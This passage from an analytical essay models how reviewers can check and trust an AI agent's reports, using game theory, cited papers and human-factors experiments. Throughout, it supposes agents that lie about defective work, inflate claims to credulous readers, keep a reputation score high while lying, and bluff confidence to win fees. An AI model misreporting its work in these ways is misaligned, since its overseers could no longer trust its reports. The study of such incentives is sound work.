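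Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, adapt this to a scale with a top, where the agent runs out of room to exaggerate. It inflates by *b*/α up to some level of quality and claims roughly the maximum for everything better. With quality equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and a bias of 0.12, their formulas give these expected losses:

| Share of readers who are credulous | Inflation below the top range | Loss of a credulous reader | Loss of a strategic reader |
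|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12 | 0.013 | – |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.118 | 0.006 |
| 0% | – | – | 0.035 |

The credulous readers bear nearly all the harm. When they make up 30% of the audience, ignoring the report would reduce their expected loss to 0.083. The strategic readers do far better than they would without credulous readers in the audience, because the agent's reluctance to push credulous readers too far makes its numbers informative.

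This makes education an awkward remedy. A credulous reader who learns to correct for the inflation gains a lot, but the agent then inflates more, which hurts the readers who haven't learned. If everyone learned, the result would be ordinary cheap talk, and each reader would lose 0.035, compared with 0.013 if everyone believed everything. Ottaviani and Squintani therefore favour reducing the sender's bias. Kartik and colleagues add that a sender who profits from credulity won't reduce its bias voluntarily, which gives regulators a reason to step in, for example with a rule that separates a bank's analysts from the colleagues who sell its services.

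An engineer who privately corrects the agent's numbers therefore doesn't protect a manager who takes them literally. She could publish her corrected figure, but if everyone relied on it, no credulous readers would remain to restrain the agent. If half the readers had been credulous before, her own loss would rise from 0.002 to 0.035, so she has more reason to keep her correction to herself.

The model assumes that the agent's behaviour reflects the actual share of credulous readers, but an AI system trained on one audience might inflate its reports just as much for another. An experiment by Cai and Wang, which Ottaviani and Squintani cite, provides some evidence that people inflate in this way. Senders with a large bias chose the highest available message 57% of the time.

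Real senders may also be honest. *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) allows for both honest senders and credulous receivers. In its model, strategic receivers sometimes respond to a more aggressive claim with a more moderate action. This makes sense if exaggerators tend to make the boldest claims. For example, if only honest senders claimed 0.9, a reader could take that claim at face value, while a claim of 1 might come from exaggerators whose work averages 0.85.

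### When cheaper checks lead to less disclosure

Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, find conditions under which making checks easier leaves every type of reviewer worse off. In the engineer's example, however, easier checks made the agent more honest, since halving the effort of a check halved the share of defective work the agent lied about.

The sender wants as many reviewers as possible to accept. It commits to a public test before learning whether the work is sound, and it cannot hide or change the result. A more informative test costs the sender more. Each reviewer sees the result, then decides whether to pay for a private check that reveals whether the work is sound. Reviewers differ in their acceptance thresholds and in how much a check costs them, and the sender knows neither.

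Suppose work is sound with probability 0.1 and reviewers' thresholds all lie very close to 0.5, so that a wrong decision either way loses them about 1. Their checking costs are initially spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the cost of public information set at 2.5 on Lukyanov and Safaryan's scale, the sender's best test passes all sound work and one-ninth of defective work. It fails 80% of jobs, and those that pass are equally likely to be sound or defective. After a pass, a check is worth 0.5 to reviewers, so half of them check and the rest accept without checking. Including acceptances after a check, reviewers accept 15% of the time, which is worth 0.15 to the sender. The test costs the sender 0.10, leaving 0.05.

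If checking costs are halved, so that they run from 0 to 0.5, every reviewer finds a check worth making after a pass and accepts only sound work. The test then wins the sender acceptances worth 0.10, which just covers the test's cost. Without a test, reviewers would start from a belief of 0.1 that the work is sound. A check would be worth 0.1 to them, so only the fifth of reviewers with checking costs below 0.1 would make one, and a tenth of those would find sound work and accept it. The sender would earn 0.02 without bearing the cost of a test, so it drops the test.

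| | Checks cost up to 1 | Checks cost up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Public test | Yes | No |
| Chance that a reviewer checks | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that a reviewer ends up certain | 90% | 20% |
| Loss from wrong decisions | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Spending on checks | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| Reviewer's total loss | 0.075 | 0.090 |
| Sender's payoff | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Reviewers check twice as often and learn much less, because the test had settled most cases without any checking. If the sender had kept the test, easier checks would have cut the reviewers' total loss to 0.050. The sender loses too. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that this happens for every threshold in a narrow band around 0.5, averaging over how hard checking is for reviewers with that threshold. The reviewers' final information would be less useful for any decision that depended on whether the work was sound.

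Other settings produce different results. When the sender can provide public information easily enough, making checks easier can lead it to disclose more. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, checks add exactly as many acceptances as they overturn, so the difficulty of checking has no effect on what the sender discloses. The theorem about every type losing also wouldn't cover an audience of the engineer and the manager, whose thresholds of 0.9 and 0.5 are far apart.

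The result depends even more on the sender's commitment, which an agent that simply writes "sound" or "defective" has not made. If the agent always wants approval, reviewers learn nothing from its words unless someone might check them, so it has no believable disclosure to withdraw. The closer parallel is a vendor deciding whether to pay for an automatic test suite whose results go straight to customers. If customers got cheap tools for testing the software themselves, the vendor might stop paying for the suite.

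### Sharing findings

A company can also help reviewers by passing on what others find. Unlike making checks easier, this gives each reviewer less reason to check, because they may hear the answer from a colleague. Lukyanov and Safaryan model this by letting each finding reach the whole audience with some probability. In their model, everyone decides whether to check at the same time, so nobody can wait to see what others find.

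Suppose two reviewers would each check with probability 0.8 if they kept their findings private. If they share all their findings, each checks with probability 0.8/1.8, or 44%. Each reviewer's chance of learning the truth from either check then falls from 80% to 69%. They are still better off on average, because they save more by checking less often than they lose through additional mistakes. If each would have checked with probability 0.4 without sharing, sharing would raise the chance of learning the truth from 40% to 49%.

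These figures apply when the sender's disclosure is fixed. When Lukyanov and Safaryan let the sender respond, they prove that sharing can still reduce information while improving welfare, but the loss of information is less than half a percentage point in the cases their proof covers. They also show that, in one range of cases with a small amount of sharing, easier checks make the sender disclose less, wider sharing makes it disclose more, and the sender gains from both.

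In a very large audience, reviewers sharing their findings can fully replace disclosure. The sender eventually runs no test and each reviewer rarely checks, but nearly everyone learns the truth because a few checks among thousands of people are enough. This requires that some reviewers can check with almost no effort and that findings reach everyone. It could fail if each finding reached only a few colleagues.

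Free riding is more harmful when the sender can lie. Suppose five engineers read one public report and share their findings, and the agent loses 4 if any of them checks. Deterring lies requires a 5/9 chance that at least one engineer checks. Each engineer knows that someone else may check, so she checks only if lies are more common than they would need to be if she were the only checker. In equilibrium, each checks 15% of "sound" reports, and the agent lies about 25% of its defective work. If the company named one engineer as the checker for each report, the chance of a check would still be 5/9, but the agent would lie about only 12% of its defective work.

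### When readers who cannot check make a sender more honest

In the one-checker calculation, every extra manager makes lying more tempting. Desai and Liu (2025) reach a different conclusion in *Reactive Marketing and the Co-Production of (In) Authenticity*, which considers companies that post messages supporting social causes. A message is authentic if the company has a real connection to the cause. An investigator examines each message and publishes a finding that is sometimes wrong. All readers see the message, but only some see the finding.

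Suppose a company has a real connection to 20% of causes, and readers support a message if they think it at least 50% likely to be authentic. The investigator confirms 90% of authentic messages and 30% of inauthentic ones. If every reader sees the finding, the company does best by posting about every cause it has a connection to and 75% of the others. Readers who see only the message then think it 25% likely to be authentic. A confirmation raises this to 50%, which is just enough for them to support it.

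That policy wins no support from readers who see only the message. To win their support, the company has to cut its inauthentic messages from 75% of the available occasions to 25%. It then loses some support from readers who also see the finding, because it posts less often. The change is worthwhile if there are more than 0.3 message-only readers for each reader who sees both.

The effect can also go the other way, with message-only readers making the company less honest. If the investigator confirmed only 60% of authentic messages, a company whose readers all saw the finding would do best to keep its messages believable even when the investigator disputed them. To do so, it would post inauthentic messages on only 14% of the occasions when it could. Message-only readers are easier to convince because they never see a dispute. With enough of them in the audience, the company would raise that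 figure to 25%.

The more hopeful result depends on the company committing to a policy before it knows whether it has a connection to the cause. Without that commitment, it would post every time, because a message is free and a bad finding brings no penalty. Message-only readers would then be 20% sure a message was authentic, and even a confirmation would leave the other readers only 43% sure, so nobody would support anything. Readers must also know the policy and refuse to support a message that isn't convincing enough, because the company would have no reason to hold back if readers were credulous.

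Desai and Liu defend the commitment assumption by pointing out that the public can see how often a company posts, so extra inauthentic messages would show up in the total. A manager who cannot read code could similarly count the agent's reports. If he knows that 70% of jobs are sound and the agent reports all of them as sound, the agent must be misreporting some, although he can't tell which from the count.

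Without commitment, sceptical readers can limit lying but don't improve on the engineer acting alone. Suppose she keeps her findings private and shares a public report with ten shop owners who have her threshold of 0.9 and know how often the agent lies. If it always lied, they would hold everything and it would gain nothing from them. In equilibrium, the engineer checks every "sound" report, each owner approves 40% of them, and the agent lies about 26% of its defective work, compared with 12% if the engineer were the only reader. If ten managers with a threshold of 0.5 replaced the owners, they would approve every time and the agent would lie about all its defective work.

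## Does making reviewers answer for outcomes bring them better reports?

The manager in the running example approves whatever the agent calls sound, because he loses only 1 from a bad approval, while the company loses 9. The company could make him answer for outcomes, for example by cutting his bonus when work he approved turns out defective. In the model, this raises *L*, the reviewer's loss from a bad approval, and changes nothing else. We again assume that each reviewer gets a separate report.

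### When a larger loss makes the agent more honest

If a check costs the manager 0.45, as it does the engineer, and the agent always says "sound", a check is worth 0.3*L* to the manager as long as he would otherwise approve. He therefore has a reason to check once *L* passes 1.5. The agent then has to lie less, and the manager checks 20% of "sound" reports, as the engineer does. The last column of the table assumes that the company gains 1 from a good approval, loses 9 from a bad one and bears the cost of the checks.

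| Manager's loss from a bad approval | Defective work reported as sound | Manager's average result per job | Company's average result per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.40 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 68% | 0.29 | −0.84 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 12% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 18 | 6% | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Making the manager bear the company's full loss gains the company 2.37 per job and leaves him only slightly worse off. Making him bear only part of the loss helps the company much less. With *L* at 2, the company would be better off turning all the work away. Charging him twice the real loss helps the company more than charging him the full loss, because the agent must then be more honest before the manager will approve anything unchecked. That brings the company part of the way to the 0.64 it would get from a binding commitment to check.

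### When the reviewer stops approving

A larger loss makes a check more valuable only while the reviewer would approve the work without one. At a belief of 0.7, with *G* at 1, the manager holds unchecked work once *L* passes about 2.33, and a check is then worth 0.7 to him however large *L* becomes. Lying keeps falling past that point in the table because the agent's partial honesty has already raised the manager's belief above 0.7.

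This limit matters when checking is hard. Suppose the manager has to hire someone, so that a check costs him 0.8, and the company sets his loss at 9. If he expects the agent to call everything sound, he holds everything without checking. The agent then gets no approvals whatever it writes, so it has no reason to become more honest. There is also a better equilibrium, in which he checks a fifth of "sound" reports and the agent lies about 23% of its defective work, but he would have to trust the reports more before checking them was worthwhile.

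If a check costs more than *G*, no loss is large enough to make the reviewer check. The company avoids bad approvals, which is better than losing 2.0 per job, but it also throws away all the sound work.

### How accountability can silence an honest agent

Accountability can also make a useful recommendation worthless. Suppose the agent knows only the probability that the work is sound, and the reviewer considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent wants approval whenever the probability is above 0.4, so it is biased, but less so than an agent that always wants approval.

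The agent recommends approving when the chance is above 0.4 and holding when it is below. A recommendation to approve therefore means that the chance is between 0.4 and 1, or 0.7 on average. Only reviewers with an acceptance threshold of at most 0.7 will follow it, so the manager (0.5) follows it and the engineer (0.9) ignores it. The manager earns 0.24 per job, almost as much as the 0.25 he would earn if he knew the exact chance. Without a recommendation he would earn nothing.

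If the company raises his loss, the value of following the recommendation is

$$\int_{0.4}^{1}\bigl(p-(1-p)L\bigr)\,dp=0.42-0.18L$$

This reaches zero when *L* is 2.33, the same figure as before, because his belief is again 0.7. Beyond that point he holds everything. Giving more detail wouldn't change his mind, because an agent with a chance of 0.6 would claim 0.95 if that claim brought approval. A more eager agent, which wanted approval for any chance above 0.2, would leave him only 60% sure when it recommended approval, so he would ignore its recommendations once *L* passed 1.5.

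Whether this silence does harm depends on whose loss *L* measures. The engineer actually loses 9 from a bad approval, and following the recommendation would lose her 1.2 per job on average, so she is right to ignore it. But if the company lost only 1 from a bad approval and penalised the manager as if it had lost 9, it would lose the 0.24 per job it gained when he trusted the recommendation.

An agent that could commit itself to a standard would respond to a stricter reviewer by raising that standard. It would promise to recommend only work with a chance above 0.8, which would leave the engineer 90% sure and just willing to approve. An agent that could not commit would break that promise as soon as it had work with a chance of 0.6. A software company could commit the agent by fixing the standard in a script it cannot change.

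### Blame for only one kind of mistake

Reviewers who answer for outcomes tend to be held accountable more for approving bad work than for holding back good work. Companies usually find out about bad approvals because defective software fails in use, but they seldom learn that work a reviewer held back was good, because nobody ever uses it.

Suppose the manager's loss stays at 1, but he gets only a tenth of the credit for good approvals, so *G* falls to 0.1. His threshold rises to 0.91, and he stops approving. A check is never worth more than 0.1 to him, so he doesn't check either. He avoids all blame, but the company gets nothing from the agent's work.

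Raising *G* and *L* together avoids this, because it keeps his threshold at 0.5 and makes a check more valuable to him. But to raise *G*, the company must reward good approvals or investigate a sample of the work he rejected.

People who disagree with an AI system can also be blamed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a fictional doctor. In the story, a patient with ovarian cancer was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on chemotherapy. Each participant read one of four versions and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether other careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

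When the AI recommended standard care, the Americans gave an average rating of 5.45 to a doctor who accepted the advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. Both German groups also favoured acceptance. When the AI recommended non-standard care, accepting and rejecting the advice got statistically equivalent ratings in all three groups. A doctor who rejected standard advice both disagreed with the AI and departed from standard care, so the comparison doesn't separate the two. It also measures what observers think, which may differ from what doctors do. But in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 32.3% of the 65 radiologists surveyed reported concern about their legal position when they overrode the AI.

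That kind of blame gives the engineer less reason to check. Suppose she loses 9 when she approves defective work and 8 whenever she holds work the agent called sound. Finding a defect then saves her only 1. If the agent always says "sound", a check is worth 0.3 to her, less than the 0.45 she loses by checking. She therefore approves everything without checking, and the agent never has to report a defect.

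### Reviewers who answer for work they cannot assess

Some reviewers are blamed for bad approvals but lack the time or skill to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that review of every decision turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. It recommends that reviewers whose employers measure throughput be able to override the system without hurting their careers. A larger penalty for bad approvals wouldn't give these reviewers more time to check.

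A larger penalty also doesn't give reviewers skill they lack. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The simulated system was wrong on 12 of the last 40 images, so these results don't directly predict performance in a clinic. Experience clearly helped, but very experienced readers still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

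Uncertainty about blame may even make such reviewers defer more to the system. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* argues that a psychiatrist who worries about defending a decision may lean on the system's output. The system then has more influence over the judgement, but the psychiatrist is still liable for it. The paper draws on general research into automation because there is little direct evidence from psychiatry.

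Reviewers may also take on blame that people would otherwise place on the machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 American participants acted as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm, and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the organisation that deployed it. A third of them assigned some fault to the AI. After learning that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, they often moved that share to the victim and the user.

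Blame encourages managers to check work only if checking reduces the blame. If a manager would lose 9 after any failure, even one that a careful check missed, he would gain less from checking and more from holding the work.

### Following the agent or deciding on its report

A reviewer who can't check could let the agent decide. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) is the source of the earlier result that this can work better than deciding from a cheap-talk report. In the example where the manager chose what share of customers would receive a change and the agent wanted a share 0.12 larger, the manager's expected loss was 0.0144 if he let the agent decide and about 0.035 if he decided from the agent's report.

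The advantage comes from having many possible decisions. In a yes-or-no decision, as in the example with the 0.4 cut-off, a reviewer who follows the recommendation ends up with what the agent would have chosen. *Accept or Reject* also finds, in a more general model, that informative cheap talk and delegation lead to the same outcome when the reviewer has no information of their own. Delegating a yes-or-no decision would therefore bring the manager no further benefit, and it would harm the engineer, who prefers to ignore the agent.

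Accountability can discourage a manager from letting an agent decide, even when doing so would benefit the company. The agent always releases the change to 12% more of the customers than the manager would like, so all the manager's losses from delegating come from releasing too widely. If his employer blamed him only for that mistake, he could avoid blame completely by releasing the change to nobody. The company's expected loss would then be 0.333, compared with 0.0144 if he let the agent decide.

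He would still delegate if the one-sided blame were milder. If releasing too widely counts nine times as heavily as releasing too narrowly, his expected loss is 0.130 when he follows the agent and 0.182 when he decides for himself. In the second case, his preferred share moves so far from the agent's that he learns almost nothing from the report. He would rather ignore the agent and release the change to a small fixed share of customers only if releasing too widely counts more than about 14.5 times as heavily.

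These figures assume that the manager knows the agent's bias. If the bias were equally likely to be 0.12 or 0.5, the expected loss under the original balanced penalties would be 0.132 from delegating, but only 0.083 from ignoring the agent and always choosing 0.5. A manager who will have to explain a failure has good reason to ask how anyone established the bias.

A reviewer might prefer to delegate but keep a veto. Dessein finds that a veto typically leaves its holder worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent that knows it can be vetoed has a reason to propose whatever will be approved, so its proposals no longer reflect only what it knows.

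An intermediary may work better. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. By filtering what reaches the minister, the senior official can make the junior's reports more credible. For some sizes of conflict, the minister then does better keeping the decision than handing it over. A manager could similarly have a cautious engineer summarise the agent's reports, although the benefit in the model depends on the intermediary choosing what to leave out.

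### What accountable people do with automated advice

The argument for accountability is that reviewers with more to lose check more, and that the agent reports more honestly as a result. Experiments on people mostly test whether accountability makes them check more, using automated aids that behave the same way whoever is using them.

People need some reason to check. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated monitoring aid. The students with the aid knew that it sometimes failed and that the other instruments were always accurate. Yet they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, they followed it in 3.92 of six cases on average. They still performed better overall than the students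 without the aid, because it was usually right.

Psychologists call such errors automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer of them when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But in *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more, but that may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

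A smaller study, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, suggests that accountability matters most when the decision aid is unreliable. In a simulated combat task, 52 students had to identify targets. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but accountability eliminated the difference. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) instead used people's dislike of losing potential earnings to put pressure on participants, who judged whether reviews were fake. With more at stake, participants used the AI's advice more appropriately and more often rejected it when it was wrong.

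Such results depend on how people have to answer for their decisions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability weakens cognitive biases, leaves them unchanged or strengthens them. A researcher interviewed by Government Executive (2017) said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The helpful kind makes people answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, without pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

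One explanation comes from the model behind *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), which predicts that people who know what their audience thinks will move towards that view, while people who don't know will examine their own reasoning more critically. An engineer who knows that her director wants the release would therefore find reasons to approve it. Similarly, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers may follow an algorithm partly because they expect that the people they answer to will value its advice.

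Employers can also use process accountability, which means judging how a reviewer reached a decision instead of how it turned out. In the running example, a credit of 0.2 for a documented check would lower the manager's net cost of checking from 0.45 to 0.25. He would then check 20% of "sound" reports even with a loss of only 1, and the agent would lie about 78% of its defective work instead of all of it. The credit avoids the one-sidedness of judging outcomes, because the manager earns it whether he approves or holds. It helps only if the company can tell a real check from a form filled in without one.

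In three experiments reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), people who had to answer for how they reached a judgement (process accountability) made better judgements on relatively simple tasks than people who had to answer for the result (outcome accountability). The advantage did not carry over to more complex tasks, in which the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Code review often resembles the complex tasks, since a line may be harmless in one program and dangerous in another. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, also describes the experimental case for process accountability and identifies blind spots in it.

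Paying for outcomes can make people avoid information. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as lenders using an AI system's predictions of who would default. If an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. The avoidance faded when the explanations appeared purely financial or left out demographics, which is consistent with participants not wanting to know about the discrimination. In a further experiment, participants undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate, so some of the avoidance may have come from misjudging how useful the explanations were.

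Researchers are now testing financial and organisational accountability for AI advice more directly. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, plan two experiments with about 400 participants each. In one, participants forecast product demand, and either they or an outside team must answer for the AI's errors. The other separates the effects of who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance and whether users can challenge the AI. Another registered trial, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, charges people for wrong answers in an object-counting task. Neither registration includes results yet.

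### How individual habits become collective ones

Reviewers learn from experience and from each other, so their response to accountability can change over time. Hila's paper on the delegation-verification dilemma, which presents a conceptual model without data, describes five ways of using an AI system. They range from accepting a conclusion only after reconstructing the reasons for it to accepting almost everything unless an error becomes obvious. In between, users may develop an answer jointly with the AI, audit each output before using it, or choose among the other approaches according to the stakes.

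In Hila's model, a user's approach changes with trust in the system, the errors the user notices and the effort of checking. Users who want to produce as much as possible start by checking little, so they find few errors and see no reason to check more. Cautious users start by checking everything and gradually limit their checks to important outputs. Users who mainly want to understand the material delegate more as their trust grows, then delegate less when errors appear.

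These individual choices can add up to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains by delegating but would be better off if everyone verified. Hila writes the benefit of delegating, when a share *n* of users do it, as

$$U(n)=\frac{P(n)}{C}+rn$$

where *P* is the quality of the result, *C* is the effort it takes and *r* is the advantage of working the same way as others. Suppose delegation takes an effort of 1 and produces quality of 0.8 − 0.4*n*, because errors spread as more people delegate. Verification takes an effort of 2 and produces quality of 0.95, and *r* is 0.2 for both.

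| | Everyone else verifies | Everyone else delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of verifying | 0.675 | 0.475 |
| Benefit of delegating | 0.800 | 0.600 |

Whatever the others do, each user does better by delegating, but when all of them delegate, everyone gets 0.600 instead of 0.675. Hila calls this outcome "delegation lock-in". It may break down if so many errors accumulate that people can no longer tell good work from bad.

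A charge of more than 0.125 for unverified work would make everyone in this example switch to verifying. Blaming users only for their own failures might not, because part of the damage from delegation falls on other people. Hila expects institutions to respond with audits, penalties and rules requiring people to document where their results came from. These measures wouldn't eliminate free riding, but they could make verification worthwhile for enough people to change the usual habit.

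Hila also describes a mixed outcome, in which a lasting minority of users keep verifying while others delegate. In that model, chance determines whether the AI is reliable, so users' habits don't affect its honesty. In the running example, however, a minority that checked more than a fifth of all "sound" reports could keep the agent honest for everyone, provided the agent couldn't tell which users were checking.

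## Does concern for future trust keep an AI system honest?

The engineer in the running example works with the same agent on one job after another. If she catches it in a lie, she can stop relying on its reports, so the agent may have something to lose by lying even when nobody checks its work in advance. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled relationships in which one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. In his model, people earn trust by being consistently accurate and useful, and they sometimes benefit from exploiting that trust.

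### Building trust and spending it

Suppose the engineer is 80% sure that the agent is honest. If it is not honest, it is strategic and gains 1 from each approval, whether or not the work is sound. They will do ten jobs together. She never checks a job before deciding whether to approve it, but after approving one she always learns whether it was sound.

On the tenth and last job, a strategic agent no longer needs the engineer's trust, so it reports "sound" whatever the facts. The engineer expects this, but she approves because she thinks only 20% of agents would do it, which is below her limit of 26%. On the ninth job, the agent does equally well by lying and by telling the truth. On the eighth, a lie about defective work would gain the agent 1 but end her trust, and the last two jobs are worth 1.7 on average to an agent she still trusts. The agent therefore tells the truth on the eighth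 job and on every job before it.

When there is no fixed last job, an honest agent can expect 0.7 approvals from each further job. If *n* is the expected number of further jobs and *d* is the chance that a lie comes to light, honesty pays when

$$0.7\,n\,d\ge 1$$

The agent needs to expect about 1.4 more jobs if every lie is discovered, and about seven more if only one in five is.

This works because the engineer holds work when she doesn't trust the report. If the manager caught the agent lying and stopped listening to it, he would instead approve everything, which is what the agent wants. To punish the agent, he would have to stop giving it work, and he would then lose the 0.4 per job he earns even when its reports are worthless.

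The engineer's threat may be weak too. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies repeated reports from a sender who is the receiver's only source of information. If the receiver ignores the sender forever after one lie, both suffer, so both have a reason to forgive and start again. The paper proves that when they can renegotiate in this way, the receiver always ends up some distance short of her best possible result.

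### Scores that miss undetected lies

Reviewers often see a score instead of a full history. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a score that rises when the sender admits to a defect and falls when someone exposes a lie. Lies that nobody notices leave it unchanged. If the sender lies about a share *u* of its defective work and a share γ of those lies comes to light, the score settles near

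$$\frac{1-u}{1-u+\gamma u}$$

Suppose an agent lies about half of its defective jobs and one in five of those lies is discovered. Out of 100 defective jobs, its record shows 50 honest admissions and 10 lies, which gives an apparent honesty rate of 83% when the actual rate is 50%.

The engineer needs an agent that is honest about at least 74% of its defective work. With the same rate of exposure, an agent could keep its score at 74% while lying about 64% of its defective work. If she trusted the score, she would approve every "sound" report and lose about 1.0 per job.

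Arcaklioglu and Eksin find that when the score changes slowly, a sender does at least as well by holding it at one well-chosen level as by alternately building it up and running it down, although alternating can do better when demand is seasonal. If the receivers know how many lies go undetected and correct for that, the sender gains nothing by managing the score, and its best policy is either to always be honest or to always lie.

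### When the wish to look good distorts reports

Concern for reputation can also make a well-meaning agent lie. Suppose the engineer is 80% sure that the agent shares her interests, but fears it may be the kind that always says "sound". If the well-meaning kind reported truthfully, a report of "defective" would prove its good intentions. A report of "sound" would lower her confidence in them from 80% to 74% until she learned how the job turned out. A well-meaning agent that wants her to listen next time therefore has a reason to call sound work defective.

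Morris (2001) showed in *Political Correctness* that an adviser who cares enough about not looking biased conveys no information. This can happen even if she values her reputation only because she wants people to listen to her good advice in future. Similarly, a developer that feared its agent looked too eager for approval could train it to attach warnings to sound code.

The wish to look well informed causes a different distortion. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026) cites Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen (2006) for the finding that this wish distorts advice even when the truth comes out later. According to *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), senders in such models typically slant their reports toward what the receiver already believes.

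Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the work is sound and has only a test result. Half of all agents have tests that are right 80% of the time, and the other half have tests that are no better than a coin toss. An agent that doesn't know which kind it has should expect its test to be right 65% of the time. A "defective" result then lowers the chance that the work is sound from 0.70 to 0.56. "Sound" is still the better guess, so an agent that maximizes its chance of being proved right reports "sound" and hides the warning. A reviewer with a threshold of 0.6 would have held the work if the agent had passed the warning on.

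A good record can make this worse. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), an expert with a high reputation is less willing to recommend anything risky because her failures are more visible. In *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2017), by contrast, when the decision maker is unsure of an expert's skill and integrity, a strong enough wish to look good on both may lead the expert to tell the truth. The decision maker then learns about the expert's skill but not about her bias, which some lying would have revealed. If later decisions matter enough, the decision maker may therefore be better off with an expert who sometimes lies.

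### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) also models a user who is unsure of both the agent's honesty and its ability, but this user sees how the agent performs only if she delegates the task. The paper describes a software engineer with a series of feature requests. For each one, an AI agent states how confident it is, and she either delegates the task or does it herself.

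In the experiment, a finished task is worth 1 to the user. If she does it herself, she always succeeds but spends effort worth 0.50. If she delegates it to an agent, she pays a fee of 0.10, which the agent keeps even if it fails. The agent has an 85% chance of succeeding at an easy task and a 15% chance at a hard one. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. The agent knows whether the current task is easy or hard and reports either high or low confidence. An honest agent always reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees over two rounds.

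The user does best to delegate when the chance of success is at least

$$1-\frac{0.50-0.10}{1}=0.60$$

so she would delegate easy tasks and keep hard ones if she could tell them apart.

Honest reporting by strategic agents is never an equilibrium in this game. In the second round, they have no later round in which their reputation matters, so they claim high confidence on any task if that wins the fee. In the first round, if the user believed that all agents reported honestly, she would take every high report to mean an easy task. Easy tasks fail 15% of the time, so she would blame a failure on bad luck and think no worse of the agent's honesty. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

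### What one failure does to trust

How much the agent overstates its confidence depends on how a failure would change the user's beliefs. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is honest and a 50% chance that it is able, and she expects strategic agents to always claim high confidence. Out of 100 tasks, she would get 75 high-confidence reports, 50 from easy tasks and 25 from bluffs. The chance of success after such a report would be 62%, just enough for her to delegate.

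If the agent then succeeds, her belief that it is able rises from 50% to 75%, but her belief that it is honest falls to 46%, because bluffers send more high reports than honest agents do. If it fails, the two beliefs fall to 36% and 13%, and she won't delegate the next task. Arghal and colleagues call a reputation fragile if it survives a success but not a failure, robust if it survives a failure, and exposed if it doesn't survive even a success, because the high report itself makes the agent look dishonest. With these payoffs, exposed reputations occur only in a narrow range, for example when the user is 85% sure that the agent is honest but almost sure that it isn't able.

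Now let δ be the weight that the agent puts on the current fee and 1 − δ the weight it puts on the next one. With a fragile reputation, a bluff on a hard task earns the current fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next. Admitting low confidence gives up the current fee and keeps the next one safe. Bluffing every time is therefore an equilibrium only if

$$\delta\ge 0.85(1-\delta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\ge 0.46$$

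| Reputation | After a high report and a success | After a high report and a failure | When the agent bluffs on every hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Trust survives | Trust survives | Always |
| Fragile | Trust survives | Trust ends | δ above 0.46 |
| Exposed | Trust ends | Trust ends | δ above 0.50 |

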